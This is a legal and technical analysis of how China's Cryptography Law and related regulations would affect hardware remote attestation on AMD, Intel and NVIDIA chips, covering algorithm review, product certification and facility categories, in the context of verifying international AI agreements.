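# China's Cryptography Law and foreign attestation keys and algorithms

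## Remote attestation and the Chinese rules that bear on it

Remote attestation lets a computing device prove to a distant party, called the verifier, what it is and what software it runs. The device signs a report with a secret key, and the verifier checks the signature against certificates that lead back to the device's manufacturer. Cloud customers use attestation to check that a rented machine is genuine before sending it confidential data. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that states use it to check each other's compliance with agreements on AI.

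China regulates the cryptography that attestation depends on. The Cryptography Law, in force since 1 January 2020, covers authentication as well as encryption, and the rules made under it control which algorithms, products and key systems certain Chinese facilities may use. The American chip makers AMD, Intel and NVIDIA build attestation into their data-centre processors, using algorithms from United States standards and certificates they issue themselves. NVIDIA designed two GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), the H20 and H800, for the Chinese market, and its release notes list both as supporting confidential computing, the protected mode in which a GPU attests.

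### How a device attests

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed the message and that nobody has changed it since, but cannot use the public key to sign. In remote attestation, the private key is the attestation key. It has to stay inside the device, because anyone with a copy on an ordinary computer could sign any report they liked.

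Chip makers get the attestation key into the device in different ways. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a signing key that the company fuses into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host machine. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a key that is unique to both one chip and one combination of firmware versions, so a chip signs with a different key after a firmware update. Intel describes a platform that derives an attestation key locally, which a second key rooted in Intel's hardware then certifies.

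A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the verifier needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a given device or organisation. The manufacturer usually signs the device's certificate with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with a root key. The verifier follows this certificate chain upward until it reaches a root that it already trusts. The root key is part of the root of trust, which is the hardware, firmware and keys that are assumed to be sound and on which the rest of the system's security depends.

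Next the device measures its software. It does so with a hash function, a procedure that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, the digest. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different digest. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out the procedure for a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. As the host loads the machine's starting memory piece by piece, the chip's firmware works each piece into a running digest. Schematically,

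mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ),

where H is the hash function, dᵢ is the piece just loaded and ‖ joins two strings. The last value depends on every piece and on their order. The firmware stores it as the launch measurement, and the host cannot then swap in other software at launch without changing it. The measurement does not reveal what the software does, however. A verifier learns something from it only by comparing it with the digest of a program that the verifier has already examined.

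An operator could record an accurate report and send it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a random number, or nonce, which the device must include in the data it signs. AMD's report has a 512-bit field filled by the software that requests the report, which is enough for a nonce or its hash. The same field can carry a public key, so that the verifier can open an encrypted connection to the machine that attested. According to Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing vendor, NVIDIA's H100 similarly signs its firmware measurement together with the values that set up such a connection.

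Written out, the device forms a report R from its identity, the measurement m and the nonce n, and computes a signature σ = Sign(k, H(R)) with its attestation key k. The verifier hashes R again and tests σ against the public key in the device's certificate. It then

- follows the certificate chain to the trusted root and checks the expiry dates
- looks for revoked certificates, which the issuer has withdrawn because, for example, a key has leaked
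- confirms that the nonce is the one it sent
- compares the measurement with the expected value.

In NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the attestation result for a GPU lists the nonce, as well as the expiry date and revocation status of the certificates for NVIDIA's reference measurements.

Passing every check shows that a genuine chip of a certain model, running certain firmware, started certain software. The checks don't show where the chip is or how many other chips the operator has that never report.

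An AI server's attestation involves its central processor as well as its GPU. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the H100's protected mode needs a central processor with a matching feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolates virtual machines from the host. NVIDIA's verification service examines the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. A server with NVIDIA GPUs and an Intel or AMD processor therefore presents evidence under two manufacturers' roots, and a legal problem with either root would affect the server's whole attestation.

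### Algorithms and root keys in current schemes

AMD's firmware specification allows only one signature method for attestation reports, ECDSA on the P-384 curve with SHA-384, and reserves every other code value. ECDSA is a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. Its security depends on the difficulty of computing d from Q. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has standardised both P-384 and SHA-384, a hash function with a 384-bit output.

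The certificates above the chip's key use an older algorithm, RSA, with 4,096-bit keys. The AMD Root Key certifies the AMD SEV Key, which certifies each chip's key. AMD has a separate root for each product line and binds the root's public key to each device. The root certificate is valid for 25 years and the chip's certificate for seven. AMD does not store chip certificates but generates them on request through its online Key Distribution System, which also publishes the list of revoked certificates. Customers can fetch certificates in advance, even for firmware versions not yet released.

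AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an alternative key for cloud providers. The provider requests a certificate for the key from AMD, then loads the key into its chips. This gives the provider some control over the key in use, but the certificate chain still ends at an AMD root.

Intel specifies ECDSA signatures on P-256, a smaller curve from the same American family, for TDX reports, which it calls quotes. The vendor enclaive traces the chain from Intel's root certificate through the certificate of a device-specific key, also on P-256, to the attestation key and then the quote. Intel places an intermediate authority between the root and the device-specific certificate. According to an older Intel specification, the owner of the attestation infrastructure creates and owns the attestation key, but a key rooted in Intel certifies it.

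Intel may also hold the secret root keys of servers with several processors, depending on how they are registered. Under one method, Intel's service permanently stores the root keys and uses them to derive the public keys it certifies. Under another, it derives the public key once and discards the root keys. A buyer or regulator can tell which method was used from a flag in the certificate.

NVIDIA has published less. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study of the Hopper generation, pieced the attestation process together from scattered material because public specifications were lacking. NVIDIA specifies its algorithms most clearly for the switch trays that link GPUs in its GB200 racks. Its *Switch System Attestation View* lists ECDSA on P-384 with SHA-384 for every attesting component, a 256-bit nonce and a certificate chain anchored in an NVIDIA authority.

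That anchor is fixed. Many of these components attest through a small external security chip, and NVIDIA supports only its own attestation certificates on those chips. Another key in the tray is held in a standard security module. For that key, NVIDIA describes a root called the NVIDIA Identity Root CA, an intermediate authority at company headquarters, and further authorities at the factories. The newer VR NVL switch trays have a different root, which NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* names as the NVIDIA Platform Identity CA.

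All three companies also run services that a verifier normally consults. Intel distributes certificates, revocation lists and information on which firmware versions are up to date. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes one service that supplies signed reference measurements, another that performs the verification, and a third that reports whether the certificates behind the reference measurements are still valid. A customer can verify a GPU locally, but Intel notes that its own local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs still obtains reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU through the service that hosts its reference measurements.

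### Why an AI agreement might need attestation

If several governments agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, or to let certain chips run existing models but not train new ones, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Satellite images and power consumption can show that a data centre exists and roughly how busy it is, but not which program its chips are running. Inspectors with full access to the machines could find out, but they would also see model weights and commercial code that the host country would want to protect. Attestation discloses less, because the verifier receives a signed digest and can match it against software that both sides have approved. In a Chinese data centre, the verifier would often be a foreign state or an international inspectorate, which would need to be confident that the signing key was in a genuine chip and that the operator had no copy.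 As of December 2026, no international agreement requires attestation in Chinese data centres, so the legal question concerns proposals.

### Where law can act on an attestation scheme

A state can regulate such a scheme at four points: the algorithms, the product, the keys and certificates, and the outside service. It may approve or refuse the algorithms, such as ECDSA for the report and RSA for the certificates above it. It can require testing and official certification of the chip or its cryptographic module. It can also determine who generates the attestation key, who holds the root, and whose signature makes the certificate chain valid. It might restrict who may offer the outside service or what data a facility may send to it. The manufacturer uses this service to supply certificates, reference measurements and revocation status.

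Solving the problem at one point can leave it unsolved at the others. A manufacturer could replace ECDSA with a Chinese signature algorithm but keep the root key in the United States. A data centre could download AMD's certificates in advance and stop contacting AMD's servers, but its chips would still sign with ECDSA under an AMD root, and its copy of the revocation list would go out of date.

### The Chinese instruments and their rank

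China's rules on cryptography form a hierarchy. The national legislature's statute is at the top, the State Council (the central government) issues regulations under it, and ministries and agencies make more detailed rules under both. Technical standards provide the specifications.

| Instrument | Issuer | Issued | In force | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | 26 October 2019 | 1 January 2020 | Definition and classes of cryptography; basic duties and powers |
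| 2023 Regulations | State Council | 27 April 2023, revising a text of 7 October 1999 | 1 July 2023 | Technical review of algorithms, protocols and key management |
| Measures on application assessment | State Cryptography Administration | 26 September 2023 | 1 November 2023 | How to assess a system's use of cryptography |
| 2025 CII Provisions | State Cryptography Administration and two other authorities | 11 June 2025 | 1 August 2025 | Detailed duties for operators of critical information infrastructure |
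| Standards | Standardisation authorities and the State Cryptography Administration | Various | Various | Technical specifications and test methods |

Article 2 of the *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2019) defines cryptography as technologies, products and services that use "specific transformation methods" for encryption protection or security authentication of information. The second purpose matters for attestation because a report's signature authenticates the device and the software measurement, even if the report itself is not encrypted. The Chinese text, *中华人民共和国密码法* (2019), calls this purpose 安全认证, and 认证 can mean certification as well as authentication.

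The Law separates the cryptography that protects state secrets from commercial cryptography, which protects everything else. It generally encourages voluntary testing and certification of commercial cryptography, but makes both compulsory for listed products that concern national security, people's livelihood or the public interest. It also provides for import licences, export controls and security reviews. Operators of critical information infrastructure (CII), the networks whose failure could do grave harm, must use commercial cryptography where other rules require it.

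Article 5 puts the "national cryptography administrative department" in charge of cryptography across the country. This is the State Cryptography Administration (SCA, 国家密码管理局), which older English texts call OSCCA. NPC Observer's *Cryptography Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the SCA as the Law's principal drafter. A draft went out for public comment in April 2017, and the legislature considered the bill twice, in June and October 2019. Article 42 lets the SCA make rules within the limits of statutes and State Council regulations.

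There are authorities above the SCA, however. Under Article 4, the Chinese Communist Party leads cryptography work, and a central leading body, which the Law does not name, sets major policy and coordinates matters of national importance. Foreign verification of Chinese AI data centres would plausibly be such a matter. If so, the SCA could examine the technology, but a higher authority would probably decide whether to accept the arrangement.

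The State Council's 2023 Regulations (*商用密码管理条例*) apply to commercial cryptography within China at every stage from research and production to import and use. Their most important addition for attestation is technical review (审查鉴定), which the Law does not contain. Under Article 9, the SCA examines the algorithms, protocols and key management mechanisms of any network or information system that laws or state rules require to use commercial cryptography. Article 29 makes the SCA responsible for planning and managing the "trust sources" of electronic certification, and is the closest the Regulations come to a rule on root certificates.

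Two sets of rules add detail. The SCA's Measures on application assessment, *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023), define the assessment as a test of whether a system uses commercial cryptography compliantly, correctly and effectively. The SCA issued the 2025 CII Provisions, *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定*, jointly with the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security. For CII, Article 9 requires products and services to pass testing and certification, the underlying algorithms, protocols and key management mechanisms to pass technical review, and purchases that may affect national security to undergo a separate review. Under other articles, the operator has duties during the planning, construction and operation of a facility, and must employ qualified key administrators.

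Standards rank lowest but contain most of the technical content. The prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended national one and GM/T a recommended standard for the cryptography industry. The recent GB/T 19714-2025 covers management protocols for public key infrastructure, the system of authorities that issues and revokes certificates. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Information Technology Security Policy* dates it to 1 August 2025. *Published Standards*, a Chinese researcher's list, includes a GM/T guide to the process of testing cryptography in information systems. Companies must follow mandatory standards and any standard they publicly declare for their own products, but the Law only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Recommended standards can matter more in practice than their name suggests,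 because the SCA's Measures direct assessors to judge a system against standards as well as laws and regulations.

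## Which facilities the rules bind

The Cryptography Law defines cryptography broadly, but most of its duties apply only to particular kinds of facility. Using a chip to sign the same attestation report could therefore be lawful in one Chinese data centre and unlawful in another.

### Attestation under the Law's definition

Attestation involves the "specific transformation methods" in Article 2's definition of cryptography. The device transforms information when it hashes the report and again when it computes a signature from the hash and its private key. Its signing function is a technology, the chip is a product, and the manufacturer provides a service when it supplies certificates or verifies reports.

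The definition names two purposes, encryption protection and security authentication, and its wording leaves some doubt about whether both are required. The official English translation joins them with "and", whereas Inside Privacy (2019), a blog by lawyers at Covington, has "or". The Chinese text has neither word, only the comma that Chinese uses between items in a list. If both were required, the Law would not cover a device that signed its reports without encrypting them.

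Article 28 of the Law makes "or" the better reading. It requires import licences for commercial cryptography that "has encryption functionality" and concerns national security or the public interest. The encryption condition would be pointless if all commercial cryptography encrypted something, and the same article imposes export controls without that condition. This implies that commercial cryptography under the Law includes cryptography that only authenticates, as digital signatures do.

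DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, warned in March 2020 against including authentication in China's testing and certification system. It argued that almost all computing and communications products now contain some cryptography for integrity or authentication.

The 2023 Regulations repeat the definition and apply it to activities within China's territory (境内). This term means the mainland, according to a translator's note in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. So the Regulations would cover a foreign-owned data centre in Shanghai, but not one in Hong Kong or a Chinese company's data centre abroad.

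### The core-function test

For about twenty years, foreign manufacturers relied on a narrower reading. The State Council's original 1999 regulations were so restrictive that strict enforcement would have kept Microsoft from selling Windows 2000 in China, as Forney reported in *China Reverses Harsh Internet Rules, Easing Threat to Trade* (2000). In March 2000 the State Encryption Management Commission, the SCA's predecessor, backed down and sent American business organisations a letter that Pottinger, in *China Eases Rules on Encryption Software* (2000), called a "clarification".

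The clarification limited the regulations to "specialized hardware and software for which encryption and decoding operations are core functions", in the translation DIGITALEUROPE quoted in September 2020. It excluded mobile phones, Windows and web browsers. ECIPE, a trade-policy think tank, describes a similar assurance that strict "Chinese-only" encryption requirements would apply only to specialised products whose core function is encryption.

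A GPU would have passed this test easily, because its core function is arithmetic and attestation is a small addition. A separate security chip that mainly stores keys and signs reports is a harder case. The clarification mentioned only encryption and decoding. But Fu Guangrui, Zhou Qi and Tan Minghui, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, count the cryptographic modules used in trusted computing as typical commercial cryptography products. Some NVIDIA switch trays use separate security chips of roughly this kind for attestation.

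The core-function test is no longer a general limit. *The Encryption Debate in China* (Laskai and Segal, 2021) reports that the first draft of the Cryptography Law omitted it. In September 2019, DIGITALEUROPE and the European chip makers' association ESIA (2019) asked for a definition of commercial cryptographic products consistent with the clarification. The legislature adopted Article 2 without such a definition. The SCA's August 2020 draft of the revised Regulations used Article 2's broad definition. DIGITALEUROPE objected again, but the State Council kept the wording in 2023.

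A similar test still appears in lists of specific products. KPMG (2021) summarises the import licensing list as covering cipher machines and cards whose main function is cryptographic operations, and VPN devices defined in a similar way. The first certification catalogue, from May 2020, is less clear. It describes a PCI-E cipher card as a hardware board with cryptographic functions and its own security protection. Read literally, that could describe a GPU plugged into a server, although the name "cipher card" suggests a dedicated device.

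A manufacturer can therefore argue that a GPU is not a cryptographic product under a given list. It would be harder to argue that the GPU's signature algorithm is outside the Law altogether. In some facilities, the rules cover algorithms and key management as well as products. Foreign governments have pressed China on this uncertainty at the World Trade Organization since 2017. METI's *China*, a review by Japan's economy ministry, lists the definitions and the scope of regulation among the points that remain unclear.

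### Systems that hold state secrets

Articles 6 and 7 divide the cryptography that protects state secrets into two classes. Core cryptography protects secrets up to the highest grade, top secret. Ordinary cryptography ("common cryptography" in the official translation) protects secrets up to the grade below.

Article 14 requires core or ordinary cryptography for state secrets in transmission and for information systems that store or process them. It covers authentication as well as encryption. This rules out American chips that sign with ECDSA, as well as Chinese chips that use the SM algorithms (China's published national algorithms for commercial use) in commercial products.

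A data centre can enter this category when the authorities classify information it holds, even if its owner and hardware stay the same. The State Secrets Law, in a Japanese translation from the trade organisation JETRO, defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that the authorities have designated by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a certain period. If the authorities classified a model's weights or training data, Article 14 of the Cryptography Law would apply to the systems that stored or processed them.

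Under Article 7, core and ordinary cryptography are state secrets, so China could not give a foreign inspectorate the procedure for checking such a system's signatures without disclosing one. By contrast, the procedure for checking a digital signature can usually be public, because the scheme's security depends only on keeping the private key secret.

China could supply a sealed device that ran the procedure and displayed the result, but the inspectorate would then have to trust a device that came from the party it was inspecting. The inspectorate's cryptographers also could not search the algorithm for weaknesses or rule out that its designers could produce valid signatures without the attestation key.

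The verifier could check a second signature made with a public algorithm. Article 14 does not expressly forbid adding one to the required cryptography, but it doesn't authorise it either. The attestation report would also contain the identity of a device and a digest of the software in a classified system, and the authorities might treat either as secret. If they did, the disclosure itself would be the legal obstacle, whatever algorithm the device used.

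### Military systems

Under Article 43, the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, makes the cryptography rules for the People's Liberation Army and the People's Armed Police. It must do so "in accordance with this Law", but the article specifies no algorithms, products or procedures. A military system that holds state secrets would in any case need core or ordinary cryptography.

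The Law contains no general permission for foreign attestation in military systems. An agreement that covered military data centres would need the Central Military Commission's approval, and the State Cryptography Administration's acceptance of an algorithm for civilian use would not be enough. The article on military cryptography names the People's Liberation Army and the People's Armed Police but not their suppliers. A defence company's own data centre might instead count as critical information infrastructure, since the defence industry is one of the sectors in which the authorities designate it.

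### How the authorities designate critical information infrastructure

The State Council's regulations on CII took effect on 1 September 2021. In the translation in DigiChina's *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021), Article 2 covers important network infrastructure and information systems in sectors such as

- public telecommunications and information services
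- energy, transport and water
- finance, public services and e-government
- defence science, technology and industry.

It also covers systems in other sectors if their destruction, loss of function or data leakage could seriously harm national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest.

A facility that fits this description becomes CII only when the department responsible for its sector identifies it as such. Each department writes identification rules and files them with the public security ministry. When writing the rules, it considers how important a system is to the sector's core business, how much harm its failure or a data leak could cause, and how other sectors would be affected. After identifying systems under these rules, the department notifies their operators and the ministry. If an operator reports a major change, the department must reconsider the system's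 status within three months, so a data centre could become CII as it grew or took on new customers.

The regulations require the department to notify the operator of the result but not to publish it, so a foreign verifier could not assume that a given data centre would appear on a public list. The parties to an AI agreement would need China to disclose each facility's status, or would have to design their scheme as if every facility were CII.

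#### Telecom operators, clouds and AI computing centres

Telecom networks are the clearest case, because the regulations name the sector and Article 32 gives telecommunications and energy priority protection. A national operator's main network would almost certainly qualify. But the authorities designate infrastructure and systems, not whole companies, so designating an operator's backbone would not automatically cover its AI data centre.

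Cloud platforms are less clearly covered. The term "information services" is broad enough to include them, and the failure of a cloud that hosts banks or government departments could affect several sectors, which is one of the factors the sector departments must consider. But the regulations do not name cloud platforms, and a small commercial cloud could fail without grave harm to anyone but its customers.

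The regulations do not name AI computing centres either. According to CSET, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, commits the state to advance construction of infrastructure such as computing power, but the article is in the chapter on support for cybersecurity and does not make computing centres CII. An outage at a centre that only trained models might do little immediate harm to the public, though a leak of its most advanced model weights might do far more. Data leakage is among the harms that count towards designation.

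### What CII operators must use

Article 27 of the Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure (CII) to use commercial cryptography only where other laws, regulations or state provisions call for it. Article 39 of the 2023 Regulations, which makes certification and technical review compulsory, has the same condition, so it binds a CII facility only if another rule requires that facility to use commercial cryptography.

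The 2025 CII Provisions leave out this condition. Article 2 applies them to designated CII in general, and Article 9 requires certification and technical review for any commercial cryptography that CII uses. On their face, the Provisions impose on every designated facility duties that the 2023 Regulations imposed on only some.

An operator could argue that the narrower rule still applies. The Provisions rank below the State Council's Regulations, and the SCA may not exceed those Regulations when it makes rules. Article 5 of the Provisions also refers operators back to the relevant laws, regulations and state provisions.

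The argument looks weak, though, because Article 5 also directs operators to use commercial cryptography to protect CII, and Article 10 requires it for core data, important data and personal information. These articles may themselves be the "state provisions" that Article 39 presupposes. Article 19 expressly penalises the use of uncertified products or unreviewed algorithms. An operator that refused to correct the violation would face a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or about $15,000 to $147,000 at the April 2026 exchange rate.

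Article 9 covers the commercial cryptography that CII uses and makes no exception for cryptography that serves someone else's purpose, so it would not help much to argue that attestation for a foreign inspectorate does nothing to protect the facility.

Neither the Regulations nor the Provisions exclude foreign cryptography by name, and Article 17 of the Provisions forbids inspectors to make an operator buy a particular brand. But this may not help a chip that signs only with American algorithms. When the revised Regulations appeared, Mok (2023), in *The Evolution and Regulation of Commercial Cryptography*, listed the possible compulsory use of Chinese algorithms as an unresolved question. Fu, Zhou and Tan anonymously asked cryptography authorities, the industry's standards committee and several testing and certification bodies, and learned that a product or system without Chinese algorithms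 might fail, depending on the technical assessment.

### Networks under the multi-level protection scheme

China grades networks by the harm that a successful attack would cause. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow this system, which English texts usually call the multi-level protection scheme. A note in the translation from CSET explains the five levels:

| Level | Harm from a successful attack |
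|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to individuals or organisations only |
| 2 | Severe harm to individuals or organisations, or a threat to social order and the public interest |
| 3 | A severe threat to social order and the public interest, or a threat to national security |
| 4 | An exceptionally severe threat to social order and the public interest, or a severe threat to national security |
| 5 | An exceptionally severe threat to national security |

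Article 41 of the 2023 Regulations requires network operators to use commercial cryptography as the scheme demands, and directs the SCA to set requirements for each level. In practice, a system's cryptography level normally follows its network grade. China Telecom's cloud arm advises customers that an important system without a grade should meet at least the third level.

The recommended standard GB/T 22239-2019 contains much of the detail. Fu, Zhou and Tan explain that networks from level two to level four must follow Chinese cryptographic standards and use technologies and products that the SCA has approved. Steptoe (2020), a law firm, notes that the standard is voluntary but that assessors use it to judge compliance with the scheme. An operator that uses ECDSA could therefore fail its grading assessment without breaking any compulsory technical standard.

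The Ministry of Public Security proposed a firmer rule in 2018. Its draft regulations would require networks at level three and above to use cryptographic technologies, products and services that the SCA recognises. Fu, Zhou and Tan, writing after the 2023 Regulations took effect, still treated the 2018 text as a draft.

According to DIGITALEUROPE, Article 39 of the SCA's 2020 draft of the revised Regulations would have made certification compulsory for CII, networks at level three and above, and government information systems. The State Council kept only CII in the final article.

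Technical review under Article 9 of the Regulations is not confined to CII, so graded networks are not entirely exempt. The SCA's September 2025 inspection list also extends beyond CII, to every system that laws or state rules require to use commercial cryptography. Article 41 imposes such a requirement, so the SCA could plausibly demand technical review of the algorithms in a graded network, including the one in an attesting chip.

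The penalties are lower than for critical information infrastructure. Under Article 62 of the Regulations, an operator that refuses to comply, or whose violation harms network security, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is trivial for an AI data centre. The accompanying order to correct the violation matters more, because the operator might have to replace or switch off the attestation scheme.

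The grade of a large AI data centre would depend on what it does. An attack that stopped a private training run might harm only the company that owned it, which suggests level one or two. Level three would be more likely if the centre provided services that many people relied on, or if theft of its models could threaten national security. Governments that agreed to monitor advanced AI would presumably choose facilities that bear on national security, which are the least likely to have a low grade.

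A single building can also contain systems with different duties. According to China Telecom's cloud arm, when a cloud platform has passed its assessment, the customer can reuse the results for the physical environment, but the customer's own system still needs testing. Attestation covers a server and its software, so a scheme would have to identify which regulated system each server belonged to, which a designation or grade for the whole building would not show.

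### Other private facilities

Article 8 allows citizens, companies and other organisations to use commercial cryptography to protect their networks and information. It does not require Chinese algorithms or products. This fairly new position is the most favourable one for an attestation scheme.

#### From permits to open use

Under the regime that grew out of the 1999 regulations, the SCA approved commercial encryption product models and their manufacturers and distributors. Users generally had to choose from approved products. No foreign-invested company obtained approval to manufacture or distribute commercial encryption products, according to Inside Privacy (2017). Foreign companies and individuals in China could apply to use foreign-made encryption if they had a legitimate business need. They needed a use permit, plus an import permit for hardware.

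In September 2017, the State Council abolished the approvals for manufacturers and distributors and the use permits for foreign users. That December, the SCA repealed its 2007 rules on the use of commercial cryptography products, along with separate rules for foreign organisations and individuals. The SCA still required approval for each product model, and approved products had to use algorithms that it recognised. According to Steptoe, a notice of 30 December 2019 confirmed that producers would no longer need certificates for their product models. The Cryptography Law took effect on 1 January 2020.

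Laskai and Segal describe the opening as a surprise, since foreign companies had expected the Law to exclude them further. In their view, Chinese officials made the change because they judged that heavy regulation had held back the encryption industry and the spread of basic security. They warn that vague terms such as "national security" and "societal public interest" would let officials exclude foreign companies again.

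Article 21 provides for equal treatment of all entities that research, produce, sell, service, import or export commercial cryptography, including foreign-invested enterprises. NVIDIA's Chinese subsidiary could invoke this provision if regulators refused it a certificate that they granted to a Chinese competitor for the same product. The article also forbids officials to use administrative means to force the transfer of cryptographic technology.

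The promise of equal treatment covers businesses but not their choice of algorithm. A rule requiring every supplier to use SM2, China's national signature algorithm, would formally treat all suppliers alike. Japan's economy ministry, METI, takes a broader view of equal treatment under trade law and says the certification and import rules may violate World Trade Organization agreements if they put foreign products at a disadvantage in practice. Such a violation might give a foreign government grounds for a trade complaint, but it would not make an uncertified chip lawful in a Chinese facility.

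#### What private operators may do now

A company needs no special permit to use a foreign cryptographic product, apart from import licensing and a few other exceptions. Fu, Zhou and Tan give the example of a foreign bank in China that uses login tokens supplied by its head office. The 2023 Regulations encourage private users to choose certified products but do not generally oblige them to. However, suppliers must obtain certification for any product in the compulsory catalogue of critical network equipment and specialised security products before selling or providing it to anyone.

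On this reading, a lightly regulated Chinese cloud could offer attestation with ECDSA and an American manufacturer's certificates. NVIDIA's H20 and H800 support confidential computing, which makes this technically possible, but that does not show that any particular Chinese cloud offers the feature to customers or that Chinese regulators have examined it. Even if a commercial cloud did offer it, that would be weak evidence about what is allowed on CII or higher-graded networks, where operators have further duties.

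The private category is also smaller than it looks, because most companies' systems fall under the multi-level protection scheme. A facility has the full freedom of Article 8 only if its grade under the scheme adds no requirement for approved cryptography, which in practice mostly means level one. Operators may be more cautious than the law requires. Laskai and Segal expected companies that were unsure of their status to buy from domestic firms that had already passed the security checks.

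### The five kinds of facility compared

The categories overlap, and a facility in more than one of them has to meet the requirements of each.

| Facility | Cryptography required | Position of attestation with foreign algorithms and keys | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems holding state secrets | Core or ordinary cryptography | Excluded as the system's required authentication; no express permission for an additional signature | Law, Articles 7 and 14 |
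| Military systems | As the Central Military Commission decides; core or ordinary cryptography for state secrets | No general permission; would need the Commission's approval | Law, Articles 14 and 43 |
| CII | Commercial cryptography with certified products and reviewed algorithms, protocols and key management | Not excluded by name, but unlawful without the required certification and review | Law, Article 27; 2023 Regulations, Articles 38 and 39; 2025 CII Provisions, Articles 5 and 9 |
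| Networks graded under the multi-level protection scheme | Commercial cryptography according to level; approved technologies and products from level two under a recommended standard | Generally allowed at level one; doubtful from level two | 2023 Regulations, Articles 9, 41 and 62 |
| Other private facilities | No particular algorithm or origin | Generally allowed, subject to import rules and compulsory certification of listed products | Law, Articles 8, 21, 26 and 28 |

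## Approval of algorithms and certification of products

A chip normally needs two approvals before it can lawfully attest in critical information infrastructure (CII). The SCA must review the cryptographic techniques the chip uses, and a certification body must examine the product that contains them. The two approvals differ in their applicants, tests and time limits, and in the obstacles they present to a foreign attestation scheme.

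### Technical review of algorithms

Article 9 of the 2023 Regulations assigns technical review to the SCA but does not itself prohibit the use of unreviewed techniques. Article 39 of the Regulations and Article 9 of the 2025 CII Provisions impose that prohibition for CII.

Operators of graded networks outside CII therefore have a weaker duty. The Regulations set a fine for breaching Article 39 but none for using a technique that has not passed review under Article 9. The SCA can still inspect these networks. Under its inspection list, the national office does this itself, normally at most twice a year for the same organisation.

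Several techniques in an attestation scheme could need review. For AMD's server chips, these would include ECDSA, SHA-384 and RSA, the protocol that carries the nonce and the report, and the mechanism AMD uses to create and certify keys. Approval of ECDSA alone would not cover the rest.

#### Conditions and papers

The SCA's service guide treats technical review as an administrative licence, with no fee and no limit on the number of approvals. A technique has to meet four conditions:

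- A system that must use commercial cryptography uses it.
- It is secure and suitable, represents the direction of advanced technology, and is innovative compared with existing techniques of the same kind.
- It contains nobody else's intellectual property, or the applicant has lawfully obtained the rights.
- It passes testing and an expert review that the SCA organises.

The applicant submits a form, a description of how the technique works and a self-assessment. The self-assessment covers security, suitability for different platforms and environments, and a comparison with similar techniques in China and abroad. The applicant must also supply code, including at least one reference implementation of every function, with test cases, comments and documentation.

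The file must also include proof of the intellectual property rights, evidence that the technique is advanced and innovative, and a statement on the technique's use from the operator of a system that must use commercial cryptography. A chip maker therefore first needs a regulated Chinese operator, such as a bank, a telecom company or a data centre, that is willing to support a foreign algorithm in writing.

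#### The vote and the time limit

The SCA has five working days to decide whether to accept an application. It then examines the papers and commissions a testing institution to evaluate the technique. A panel of experts considers the test results and judges the technique's security, suitability, technical advancement and innovation.

At least three quarters of the experts on the panel must support an application, and the SCA bases its decision on the panel's opinion. The guide does not give the panel's size or explain how the SCA chooses its members.

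The SCA must decide on an application within 20 working days, not counting the time spent on testing and expert review. These are the two longest steps, so the limit gives an applicant little idea of when to expect an answer. An applicant who is refused can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue.

Approval expires after a period stated in the decision, and the holder must apply for renewal at least 30 days before it expires. The decision can also limit the approved uses, so the SCA could in principle approve ECDSA only for attestation to a named inspectorate and keep Chinese algorithms for every other use. This would be a much smaller concession than accepting ECDSA throughout China's critical infrastructure.

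### Could a foreign signature algorithm pass?

The service guide does not require the algorithm or the applicant to be Chinese. ECDSA would probably satisfy several of the conditions. Cryptographers have studied it for decades, it runs on almost every kind of processor, and reference code is freely available. It has been a United States federal standard since 2000, so applicants should have little trouble showing they have the right to use it.

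Innovation is the criterion that an application for ECDSA is most likely to fail, because ECDSA is older than China's SM2, which also uses elliptic curves for digital signatures. An applicant could show that ECDSA is more widely used, but the guide's criteria include innovation as well as suitability.

Applied literally, the novelty condition would also exclude SM2 if someone submitted it today. The SCA presumably treats the algorithms in its own published standards as already approved and reviews only new submissions. If so, the novelty condition would apply to ECDSA but not to SM2.

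The applicant could instead present the whole attestation scheme as the innovation. A protocol that lets foreign inspectors verify an AI agreement without seeing model weights would be new, even if it used an old signature algorithm. The guide covers protocols and key management as well as algorithms, so it may allow this approach. The experts would still have to accept ECDSA as a component of the scheme.

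A post-quantum signature algorithm would have a better claim to novelty. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two such standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, designed to withstand quantum computers large enough to break both ECDSA and SM2. It might be harder to persuade Chinese experts to trust an algorithm that an American agency had selected. The panel could also compare it with Chinese post-quantum designs, which would weaken the case for innovation. Approval would not help existing AMD chips, whose attestation reports can carry only ECDSA signatures.

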